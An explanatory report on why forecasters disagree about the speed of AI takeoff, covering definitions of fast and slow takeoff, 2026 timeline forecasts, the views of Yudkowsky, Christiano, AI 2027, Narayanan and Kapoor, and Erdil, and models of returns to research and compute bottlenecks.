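# Why forecasters disagree about AI takeoff: specific inputs, models and worldviews

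## What takeoff means and how a disagreement about it can be taken apart

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and its speed is measured by how long that period lasts. The starting point is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across intellectual work, and the end point is superintelligence. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so every statement about its speed is a forecast, and the forecasts differ widely. Some researchers expect takeoff to last a few months, others expect decades, and some doubt that anything deserving the name will happen.

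The idea behind the fastest forecasts goes back to at least 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would bring on an "intelligence explosion" (cited in Toner, Beers and colleagues, *When AI Builds AI*, 2026, a report on an expert workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology). An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research explained how this could happen. Perhaps only dozens of top human researchers drive the biggest advances in AI today, and a company whose AI could match them could run thousands or millions of copies. Each generation of AI could then design the next. If the loop runs on better algorithms alone, with a fixed stock of chips, it is a *software* intelligence explosion.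 A person can expect a takeoff without expecting either kind of explosion, for instance because they think chips and factories will improve steadily for long enough.

### Speed and arrival

*Timelines* are forecasts of when a given level of AI arrives. You can't tell from a timeline alone how fast progress will go afterwards. Suppose Maria doesn't expect AGI until 2060, because she thinks several basic discoveries are missing, but expects superintelligence three months later, because the last discovery will let AI redesign itself. Peter expects AGI in 2028 but thinks getting from there to superintelligence will take forty years of building factories and running slow experiments. Peter therefore expects superintelligence about eight years later than Maria does, even though he expects AGI thirty-two years earlier.

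Peter's combination may be common. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that many people who are not very worried about catastrophe seem to combine very short timelines to AGI with a very slow takeoff. A decade ago, people argued about whether AGI was twenty years off or more than a century. Now even relative skeptics often say ten years or five, and Cotra thinks this apparent agreement has obscured a deeper disagreement about what happens after AGI. She adds that people with the very shortest timelines tend to mean a less advanced milestone by "AGI", which makes the takeoff that follows look longer.

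### What "fast" and "slow" measure

The classic measure of takeoff is calendar time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from AGI to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, a slow takeoff on Bostrom's scale lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The start and end points are both vague, because people disagree about which system would count as AGI and even more about how far beyond human ability superintelligence begins.

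Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more precise definition based on economic growth. He would call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, more than nine times the rate in the richest economies, which grow by roughly 2 per cent a year and take 35 years to double. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale if the whole transition took a few years.

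Christiano's test also depends more on the order of events than on how long they take. Imagine a world economy that doubles between 2030 and 2034 and doubles again during 2035. That is a slow takeoff, because AI had already transformed the economy before the year of fastest growth. An economy that grows at 2 per cent until 2060 and then doubles within a year has a fast takeoff, even though it happens a quarter of a century later. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected to this usage in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* and suggested "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to be quicker in calendar time, since AI would be feeding back into AI development from early on. When Christiano discussed his essay with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of an abrupt takeoff, one heading in the transcript was "Slower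 takeoff means faster progress". Cotra, however, expects slower takeoff to go with *longer* timelines. The two claims are compatible, because by "slow" Cotra means that the change takes a long time and Christiano means that it builds up gradually.

Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology. She supposes that by mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields will then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, progress stays close to the old pace for some months while AI improves itself, and then centuries of progress follow within months or less. On the "slow" view, AI also has to automate the physical production behind it, which takes longer, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many skeptics expect research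 to speed up modestly, or expect automation only to save it from stagnating.

The speed of AI research is a fourth measure and has the most recent data. In autumn 2026 METR reported on its investigation inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. He writes that METR also estimated that AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration.

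A takeoff can be fast by one of these measures and slow by another. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether an AI good enough to do AI research would quickly become good at other things too. If it needed large amounts of fresh data, or slow trial and error, in every new field, research inside one company could become many times faster while the economy outside barely changed. Two people could expect exactly this and still disagree about whether to call it a fast takeoff or a slow one.

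### Three levels of disagreement

Forecasters who agree on what their terms mean can still disagree at any of three levels. Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Ben, disagree about how long a builder will take to put up the walls of an extension.

They may have a *parameter disagreement*, which means they accept the same model but put different numbers into it. Both divide 12,000 bricks by the number the crew lays in a day. Ann thinks the crew lays 2,400 a day, so she gets five days, while Ben thinks it lays 1,200 and gets ten. Counting the bricks the crew lays in one morning would settle the disagreement.

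Or they may have a *model-structure disagreement*, a disagreement about which variables and mechanisms the model should contain. Say Ben accepts Ann's figure of 2,400 bricks a day but points out that an inspector has to approve the foundations before anyone lays a brick, and that inspectors take six weeks, so his estimate is now seven weeks. Doubling the crew would halve Ann's estimate but cut Ben's by only two and a half days. To settle this, they would have to find out what actually delays building jobs, since counting bricks no longer helps.

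A difference in *worldview* is more basic. A worldview is a person's general assumptions about how change happens and which kinds of evidence to trust, held before the particular question comes up. Ann trusts a careful plan for this house, while Ben expects the extension to finish late because nine of the last ten in the street did, though he cannot say what will delay it. Facts about bricks and inspectors will not change his forecast much, and Ann can always answer that this builder is better than the others.

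Forecasts of AI show the same pattern. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, use the same mathematical model of AI progress but give it different inputs. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that the length of coding task AI can complete was doubling every 4 months, while Lifland estimated every 4.5. They also differed on other inputs. Their median dates for the same milestone were mid-2028 and mid-2030, respectively. In August the project gave their estimates of how steeply AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, improves. On the model's scale, Kokotajlo's estimate was 3 and Lifland's was 2.3. Each also adjusts the model's output by judgement, so the inputs may not explain the whole gap, but most of the disagreement is over numbers.

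The differences at the workshop often went deeper, and Toner and colleagues found that participants easily talked past each other. Some had in mind a model in which AI automates a growing share of research and multiplies its productivity, first by a fifth or so, then tenfold, then a thousandfold. In the same model, progress can also fizzle if each round of research yields too little to drive the next, so people who share the model but disagree about whether progress explodes or fizzles disagree about a parameter. Other participants had different models in mind. In one, AI cannot automate some parts of research, and those parts set the pace however fast the rest becomes (engineers know this as Amdahl's law). In another, progress may be rapid but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

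A disagreement about a model's structure can be turned into one about a number. For example, Ann could add a term for the inspector's delay to her model and set it to zero, while Ben sets it to six weeks. Economists and forecasters often do this, and it is useful when both sides accept the larger model.

People's worldviews affect how they interpret evidence that doesn't fit their forecasts. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI models struggling to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expect fast progress blame poor software tools that someone will soon fix. Similarly, when AI automates more research tasks, the fast camp sees an accelerating feedback loop, and the slow camp suspects that the tasks automated so far were the ones that were easy to specify and check. Each side can explain why events will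 return to its own forecast. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the disagreement in advance.

### Crux and double crux

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger question. A *double crux* is a question that is a crux for both sides of a disagreement. The term also refers to the method of looking for one. In the second version of Ann and Ben's quarrel, the double crux is when the inspector will come. Ann would give up her estimate of five days if she learned of a six-week queue, and Ben would give up his estimate of seven weeks if he learned that the inspector was coming tomorrow. The crew's daily output matters much more to Ann's estimate than to Ben's, so arguing about it might not bring them closer to agreement.

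A double crux can be hard to find. Davidson told Transformer that limited computing power was the strongest objection to a software intelligence explosion. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, argued to the same outlet that automating the research effort alone would not produce enormous progress. Whether computing power would run short may be a crux only for Davidson, even though it looks like one for both men. Erdil was also persuaded that AI needs data from the messy real world that no amount of reasoning can replace, so he might keep his view even after learning that computing power was no obstacle.

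### The forecasts of 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the AI Futures Project's newest dates. The results from the expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, are far from those dates. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the panel's results with the project's April forecast. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported them. Each row of the table has its own definition of the event.

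| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work | Medians mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely during 2027 |
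| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026, in Lee | AGI: beats the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024, in Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
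| AI Impacts survey, December 2024, in Portfolio | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |

Definitions matter. Two wordings that sound nearly equivalent produced dates 56 years apart in the AI Impacts survey, and the researchers who ran it could not fully explain why. Some forecasts have no definition. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without stating what would count. Forecasts also differ in their conditions. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and the institute's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

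Still, definitions cannot explain the gap between the forecasts of Lifland's group and the panel. Apart from the limit on cost, top-expert-dominating AI is the harder target, yet the group gives it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. The group's two November forecasts also imply a view of takeoff, since they leave a substantial chance that AI will go from taking over AI research to surpassing experts at nearly everything within the same year.

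Timing explains part of the difference, because the panel answered in April and May, months before METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues call that report the biggest single influence on their new dates, and they read it as implying that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even with the most aggressive version of their model, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland wrote that his median for the superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

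Others changed their views in the opposite direction after seeing the autumn's evidence. The same month, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argued that AI does far worse on real work inside companies than benchmarks and the *AI 2027* scenario would suggest. By his account, the length of real tasks that AI could finish at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied, and the gap was widening. Naam relied mostly on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic had not released comparably detailed figures, whereas METR's estimate came from inside Anthropic.

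## Three views of takeoff in their holders' own terms

What someone thinks drives a takeoff determines how much METR's finding about Anthropic or Naam's about OpenAI should change their mind. On the most dramatic view, the important changes come soon after AI can improve itself without help. Others expect the same feedback loop but think it will build up through recognisable stages. People who expect gradual change think the pace depends mainly on how quickly the rest of the economy can adopt AI.

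### Abrupt takeoff

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (often dated 1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often omit this condition, though Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity* quotes it. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

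Good's conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, which designs one 5 per cent better, which designs one 2.5 per cent better, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. An explosion also requires the improvements to stay large.

The central question in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is the size of the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra intelligence an AI gets when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He explained the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above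 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1.

Fermi's reactor had a neutron multiplication factor, *k*, of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had alone given the same *k*, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth therefore depends on both the size of each gain and how quickly it can be reinvested.

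Yudkowsky used *k* to distinguish three futures, though he didn't claim that minds behave like uranium. If *k* is below 1, AI research yields less and less and the process fizzles. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, a view he attributed to the economist Robin Hanson. If it is far above 1 and reinvestment is quick, an AI can rewrite its own software or rent more computers and become vastly more capable before anyone has time to build a new chip factory. Yudkowsky expected this third future.

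His main evidence came from human evolution. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it grew, natural selection should have needed far longer for each new step. But going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, even though selection worked through random mutation, without foresight. People have also never been able to put the profits from farming, science or computers into larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could put its gains into equivalent improvements to itself, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history. He also thought intelligence could rise well above the human level, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

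The argument for a jump combines these points. Natural selection put roughly steady pressure on human intelligence from outside, whereas a self-improving AI uses its own intelligence to improve itself. If that intelligence is too low, the AI finds a few small improvements and then gets stuck until people help it. If it is high enough, each gain speeds up the next. Yudkowsky called this "bottleneck or breakthrough". An AI could improve itself slowly and steadily only in a border region between the two, which need not be wide, and it would already be moving out of that region. Observers might therefore see a series of AIs get stuck before one keeps improving at an accelerating pace.

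The AI that breaks through wouldn't have to be ultraintelligent in Good's sense. It might make less clever improvements than a human computer scientist but many more of them, and it could be good at designing AI while being poor at persuading people. Yudkowsky's median guess put the required ability well above that of an improved compiler (a program that translates and tidies up other programs) but significantly below that of a fast AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann working in parallel. Getting from there to superintelligence might take years, months, days or seconds. He expected one project to pull ahead of all the others, because a seven-day lead could become decisive if the leader's AI improved enough in that time.

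The evolutionary evidence is thin. It comes from a single lineage, and Yudkowsky described his comparison of the intervals as "incredibly oversimplified", partly because selection pressure was probably rising as hominids became smarter. It is also unclear how to classify the AI systems of 2026, which do a good deal of AI research but still depend on people. They could be in the narrow border region he described, or they could be stuck systems that get a lot of outside help, since his dichotomy applies only to an AI that works alone.

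*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) bears on the fastest versions of this story. Ord studied models in which capability goes to infinity at a definite date. Nobody expects this literally, but such a curve might describe part of a real takeoff. Ord showed that the curve can become vertical only if the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation took three months to train, there would be only eight in two years, so even if each were a thousand times better than the last, capability would be enormous but finite. Growth could still be faster than exponential. But a takeoff that lasts days requires an AI that can improve itself without waiting for long training runs, as the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario does by rewriting its own code.

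### Continuous but rapid takeoff

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, thought the real disagreement was about what happens before anyone builds a very powerful AI. He argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one. That AI will also have enormous effects, with economic growth almost as fast and military uses almost as important. Because the same reasoning applies to each earlier AI, he concluded that AI will be changing the world some years before the most powerful systems exist.

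This is why Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The argument also applies to self-improvement. AIs that are mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is excellent at it, and they will already have sped up research by the time it arrives.

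One objection to Christiano's view is that people transformed the world and chimpanzees did not, although the two are closely related. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build a civilisation. If it had been, they might have been much better at it, and the step from chimpanzees to people would have looked smaller. AI companies do select for usefulness, and they have a strong incentive to find such gains early.

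Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how much a slightly worse AI can do. A reactor with a *k* of 0.99 is only slightly worse than one with a *k* of 1.01, yet its chain reaction dies out while the other's keeps growing. If self-improvement works like this, the slightly worse AI could have little effect, and we would learn little from Christiano's chain of predecessors about what happens at the threshold. But people can keep making improvements to an AI with a *k* of 0.99 themselves, and each one would lead to far more further improvement than it would with a *k* of 0.5. Christiano's argument therefore looks stronger while people are still closely involved in the research.

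In 2018 Christiano gave a fast takeoff, by his own definition, a 30 per cent chance. He later raised this to 40–50 per cent in a comment on the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. There he used a simple model in which AI can replace people, so total output is the sum of what people and AI produce. If AI's output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. Total output then rises from two to four times what people produce. Over the previous four years, AI had gone from producing almost nothing to matching people. Together with ordinary growth, this was enough to double the economy, so the takeoff counts as slow.

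Suppose AI's output grows tenfold every year. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI starts that year producing an eighth as much as people. AI produced almost nothing four years before that, so over the previous four years the economy grew by about an eighth plus ordinary growth, far short of doubling. Progress this quick therefore fails Christiano's test and counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI's output rises smoothly throughout.

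*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes a takeoff of this kind. Its central quantity is the *AI R&D progress multiplier*, the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic research. If the multiplier is 5, researchers make as much algorithmic progress in one month as they would in five months without AI. In the scenario, takeoff begins in March 2027 with a "superhuman coder". A company could run thirty times as many copies of this system as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the best engineer. *AI 2027* still sets the multiplier at only 5, because coding is just one part of research. Somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and the supply of chips to run them on is limited.

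The next milestone is an AI that matches the best human researchers at all the intellectual work of AI research, with a multiplier of 25. After it come an AI researcher far better than any person, with a multiplier of 250, and superintelligence, with a multiplier of about 2,000. The scenario estimates the length of each stage by taking the time people would need to make the same progress without AI and dividing it by the multiplier. By its estimate, people would need about four years to get from the superhuman coder to the AI that matches the best researchers. That stage would take almost ten months with a constant multiplier of 5 and two months with a constant multiplier of 25. Since the multiplier rises along the way, the scenario allows about five months. It estimates that the next stage would take people about nineteen years and allows three months for it. In the scenario, superintelligence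 arrives in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder.

*AI 2027* shares Christiano's view that weaker AI speeds up the work on stronger AI. But nine months is too short for the world economy to double over four years first, so its takeoff is fast by his definition. Most of the change happens inside one or two companies, before the rest of the economy can catch up. The forecast depends heavily on the nineteen years and the multipliers, which are largely the authors' judgements. Nobody has data to check those judgements for an AI far beyond any human researcher.

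Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a more cautious version of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They think AI could compress years of its own progress into months or less and that governments should prepare for this, but they don't say it will happen.

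Chan and colleagues start their argument from the number of researchers AI could supply. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate around ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In tests of AI research, models used about half a million tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run a workforce of about 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ only thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI able to do expert research will need no more computing power to run than today's models, which may be wrong.

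Chan and colleagues averaged existing estimates of the returns to research to see how quickly the feedback loop could speed up progress. With full automation and no other bottlenecks, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the second doubling would take 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the first nine about 17 months in all. By then progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

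The authors list several reasons this might not happen. New ideas may become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and the estimates of returns are too uncertain to rule this out. Experiments may need more computing power as models get larger. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, and although AI can generate its own practice data in mathematics and coding, this may not work in biology. Some research tasks may resist automation. Training runs can take three months or more, which is the delay that matters in Ord's analysis. Chan and colleagues say that direct evidence is missing on several of these points.

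They also say that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. They cite Anthropic's own measurements, which show that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The share of work that AI does is different from the speed-up it provides. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, with no tasks done in parallel, research would go only a third faster.

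### Gradual change

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They consider AI important and compare it to electricity and the internet. They call it "normal" because they expect it to spread as those technologies did and think its largest effects will take decades.

They separate progress in AI *methods*, such as new models and ways of training them, from the development of *applications*, the products that people build with those methods. They separate both from *adoption*, when people and organisations change how they work to make use of the products. Suppose a laboratory takes a year to develop a model that can read medical scans. A company then spends four years turning it into a product that works with hospital records and satisfies regulators, and hospitals take fifteen more to retrain staff and settle who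 is liable for mistakes. If AI makes the laboratory ten times as fast, the whole process takes 19.1 years instead of 20. (The figures are invented, but they show why Narayanan and Kapoor are less impressed by faster research than Kokotajlo is.)

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners worked out how to redesign the building, give each machine its own motor and reorganise the work, which took about forty years.

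Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI can't become very capable in most fields without feedback from real use. A self-driving car company, for example, has to drive on public roads to discover rare dangers, but it can't safely put many cars on the road until it has dealt with most of those dangers, so it expands in small steps. Medicine has similar problems. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, sold a sepsis prediction tool that had done well in the company's own tests, but outside researchers found that it missed about two thirds of cases. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time the prediction was of little use. Much of the knowledge people rely on at work has never been written down, and in fields such as drug development the law rightly limits how quickly anyone can experiment.

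They also disagree with Yudkowsky about how far AI could exceed human ability. For instance, they think chance limits how accurately anyone can forecast political events, and that trained people are already close to that limit, so greater intelligence would not help much. People also use tools, so a fair comparison would be between AI and people using whatever tools they have, including AI.

One objection to this view is that people adopted chatbots far faster than factories adopted electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates the change. A 2024 survey found that about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but that its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown since then. AI companies also fit their view less well, because they don't need to persuade institutions such as hospital boards, their researchers build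 the tools they use, and a computer can often check the results within hours. If AI research is one of the few activities in which methods, applications and adoption can all move quickly, it could speed up long before other work does. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this and still expect hospitals to take decades to adopt AI. The harder question for them is whether much better AI would find ways around the delays.

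People who hold the *broad-automation* view also doubt that automated research will drive the largest changes, but they expect much faster growth in the end. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that deliberate research explains only a modest part of past economic growth. Investment in machines and buildings and what firms learn by making things also matter a great deal. Research jobs involve much more than abstract reasoning, because researchers also handle equipment, coordinate with colleagues and deal with unexpected problems. An AI that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI to spread through the economy before or while it takes over research, and they think most of its value will come from ordinary labour, which is a far larger market.

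*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), an earlier paper by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives the reason for expecting rapid growth afterwards. Today, investment can give the economy more machines but not more workers. If AI can do the work that people do, investment can add workers too. Doubling both the machines and the AI workers then roughly doubles output, which pays for the next doubling, and new ideas speed this up further. Erdil and Besiroglu thought growth of around 30 per cent a year was plausible under these conditions, but they cautioned against being very confident.

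An economy growing by 30 per cent a year doubles in about 2.6 years. If such a doubling came before any year in which output doubled, it would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, although it would change the world faster than anything in economic history. Erdil differs from Christiano mostly on when this growth will start. In April 2025 he expected AI to be able to do all remote work by around 2045, because he thought it still lacked several important abilities and would need much more computing power to gain them. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, he and Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Horsepower increased enormously, but so did farming output, transport, trade and finance, and each depended on the others.

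Erdil and Besiroglu therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that a laboratory full of brilliant AI researchers would not be enough. The two pairs disagree about whether, once AI can do most jobs, its effects will still be delayed for decades while people adapt.

### Four questions

| | Abrupt takeoff (Yudkowsky) | Continuous but rapid takeoff (Christiano; *AI 2027*) | Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Broad automation (Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett) |
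|---|---|---|---|---|
| What drives progress? | An AI that uses its intelligence to improve its own design | AI that takes over a growing share of the work, including AI research | New methods, but above all the development of applications and their adoption | AI workers and machines throughout the economy, paid for by rising output |
| What limits it? | Too little intelligence to keep improving without help; little else once the AI breaks through | The quality of the AI available at each stage; in *AI 2027*, also chips for experiments and judgement about which to run | The need for feedback from real use, safety rules and the pace at which organisations change | Abilities that AI still lacks, real-world data, computing power and investment |
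| How visible is it beforehand? | Perhaps hardly at all, since earlier AIs get stuck | Christiano: very, because the economy is already growing fast. *AI 2027*: mainly inside AI companies | Very, because adoption takes so long | Very, in AI companies' revenue, investment and economic growth |
| How long does it take? | Anything from seconds to years | Christiano: probably several years of rapid growth. *AI 2027*: nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence | Decades | Perhaps two decades until AI can do all remote work (Erdil), then output could double every few years |

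## Returns to research, compute bottlenecks and the value of experiments

If AI takes over AI research, two numbers largely determine whether software progress speeds up or peters out. The returns to research, *r*, measure how much software improves for a given amount of research. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as computing power ("compute") for experiments. A software intelligence explosion requires both to be fairly high.

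### Returns to research

Software efficiency is how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. It doubles when a better algorithm needs half the chips for the same job. The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. If people have put in 1,000 years of work, another 1,000 years will double efficiency twice if r is 2, but raise it by only 41 per cent if r is 0.5.

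Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the feedback loop with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, four copies need four and a half months, so progress is slowing even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half. Progress accelerates whenever each doubling needs less than twice the work of the last.

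To double efficiency, researchers have to multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. Each doubling also doubles the AI workforce. If research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, and extra researchers don't duplicate or hinder each other's work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. When r is above 1, the exponent is negative, so the doublings get shorter.

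If the first doubling takes six months and r = 2, each later doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, and ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take about 20 months. At r = 1.2, ten doublings take 38 months. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the one before, and ten take 148 months, or more than twelve years. Early data would do little to distinguish these cases, because after two doublings the fastest would be less than three months ahead of the slowest.

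Progress can still be rapid for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which AI researchers initially double software efficiency every month and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in the first year. Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of the chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore also models how far away those limits are and how much automation initially speeds up research.

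### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in human research effort. Eth and Davidson relied mainly on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. For computer vision, Epoch's median was 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

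These figures cover efficiency alone. Eth and Davidson thought r might be up to twice as high after counting other improvements such as better prompting, and perhaps twice as high again after counting new abilities. They estimated a range of roughly 1 to 4, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments, which a software intelligence explosion would lack. They considered such an explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed fixed and nobody intervened. But their final range has 1 in the middle, and both the upward and downward adjustments are judgements.

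Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also found problems with the data. Counting papers on language processing to measure research effort on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" borrowed from computer vision. Counting staff and chips at AI companies misses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. The figures for software progress are long-run averages that would hide any recent acceleration. Ho and Whitfill concluded that these errors could make estimates of r too high or too low.

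The number of papers with similar estimates is also a poor guide to how much evidence there is. Davidson and Houlden drew heavily on the same estimates as Eth and Davidson. A LessWrong commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that half the inputs to one calculation came from asking five lab employees to guess.

Ho and Whitfill also made a new estimate of r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. The company's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, their guess at its share of research spending, so total research inputs grew just over threefold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which puts r just below 1. The estimate still assumes that compute keeps growing along with the workforce.

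### What happens when compute stays fixed

To work out what extra researchers can do with a fixed number of chips, economists often use a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. Let K be compute and L be research labour, by people or AI. With equal weights,

research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher.

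If K and L both start at 1, output is also 1. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If K stays fixed, output can therefore never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). This ceiling is 2 when σ is 0.5 (ρ = −1) and 32 when σ is 0.83 (ρ = −0.2).

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
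| 1 | 32 times | No ceiling |
| 2 | 266 times | No ceiling |

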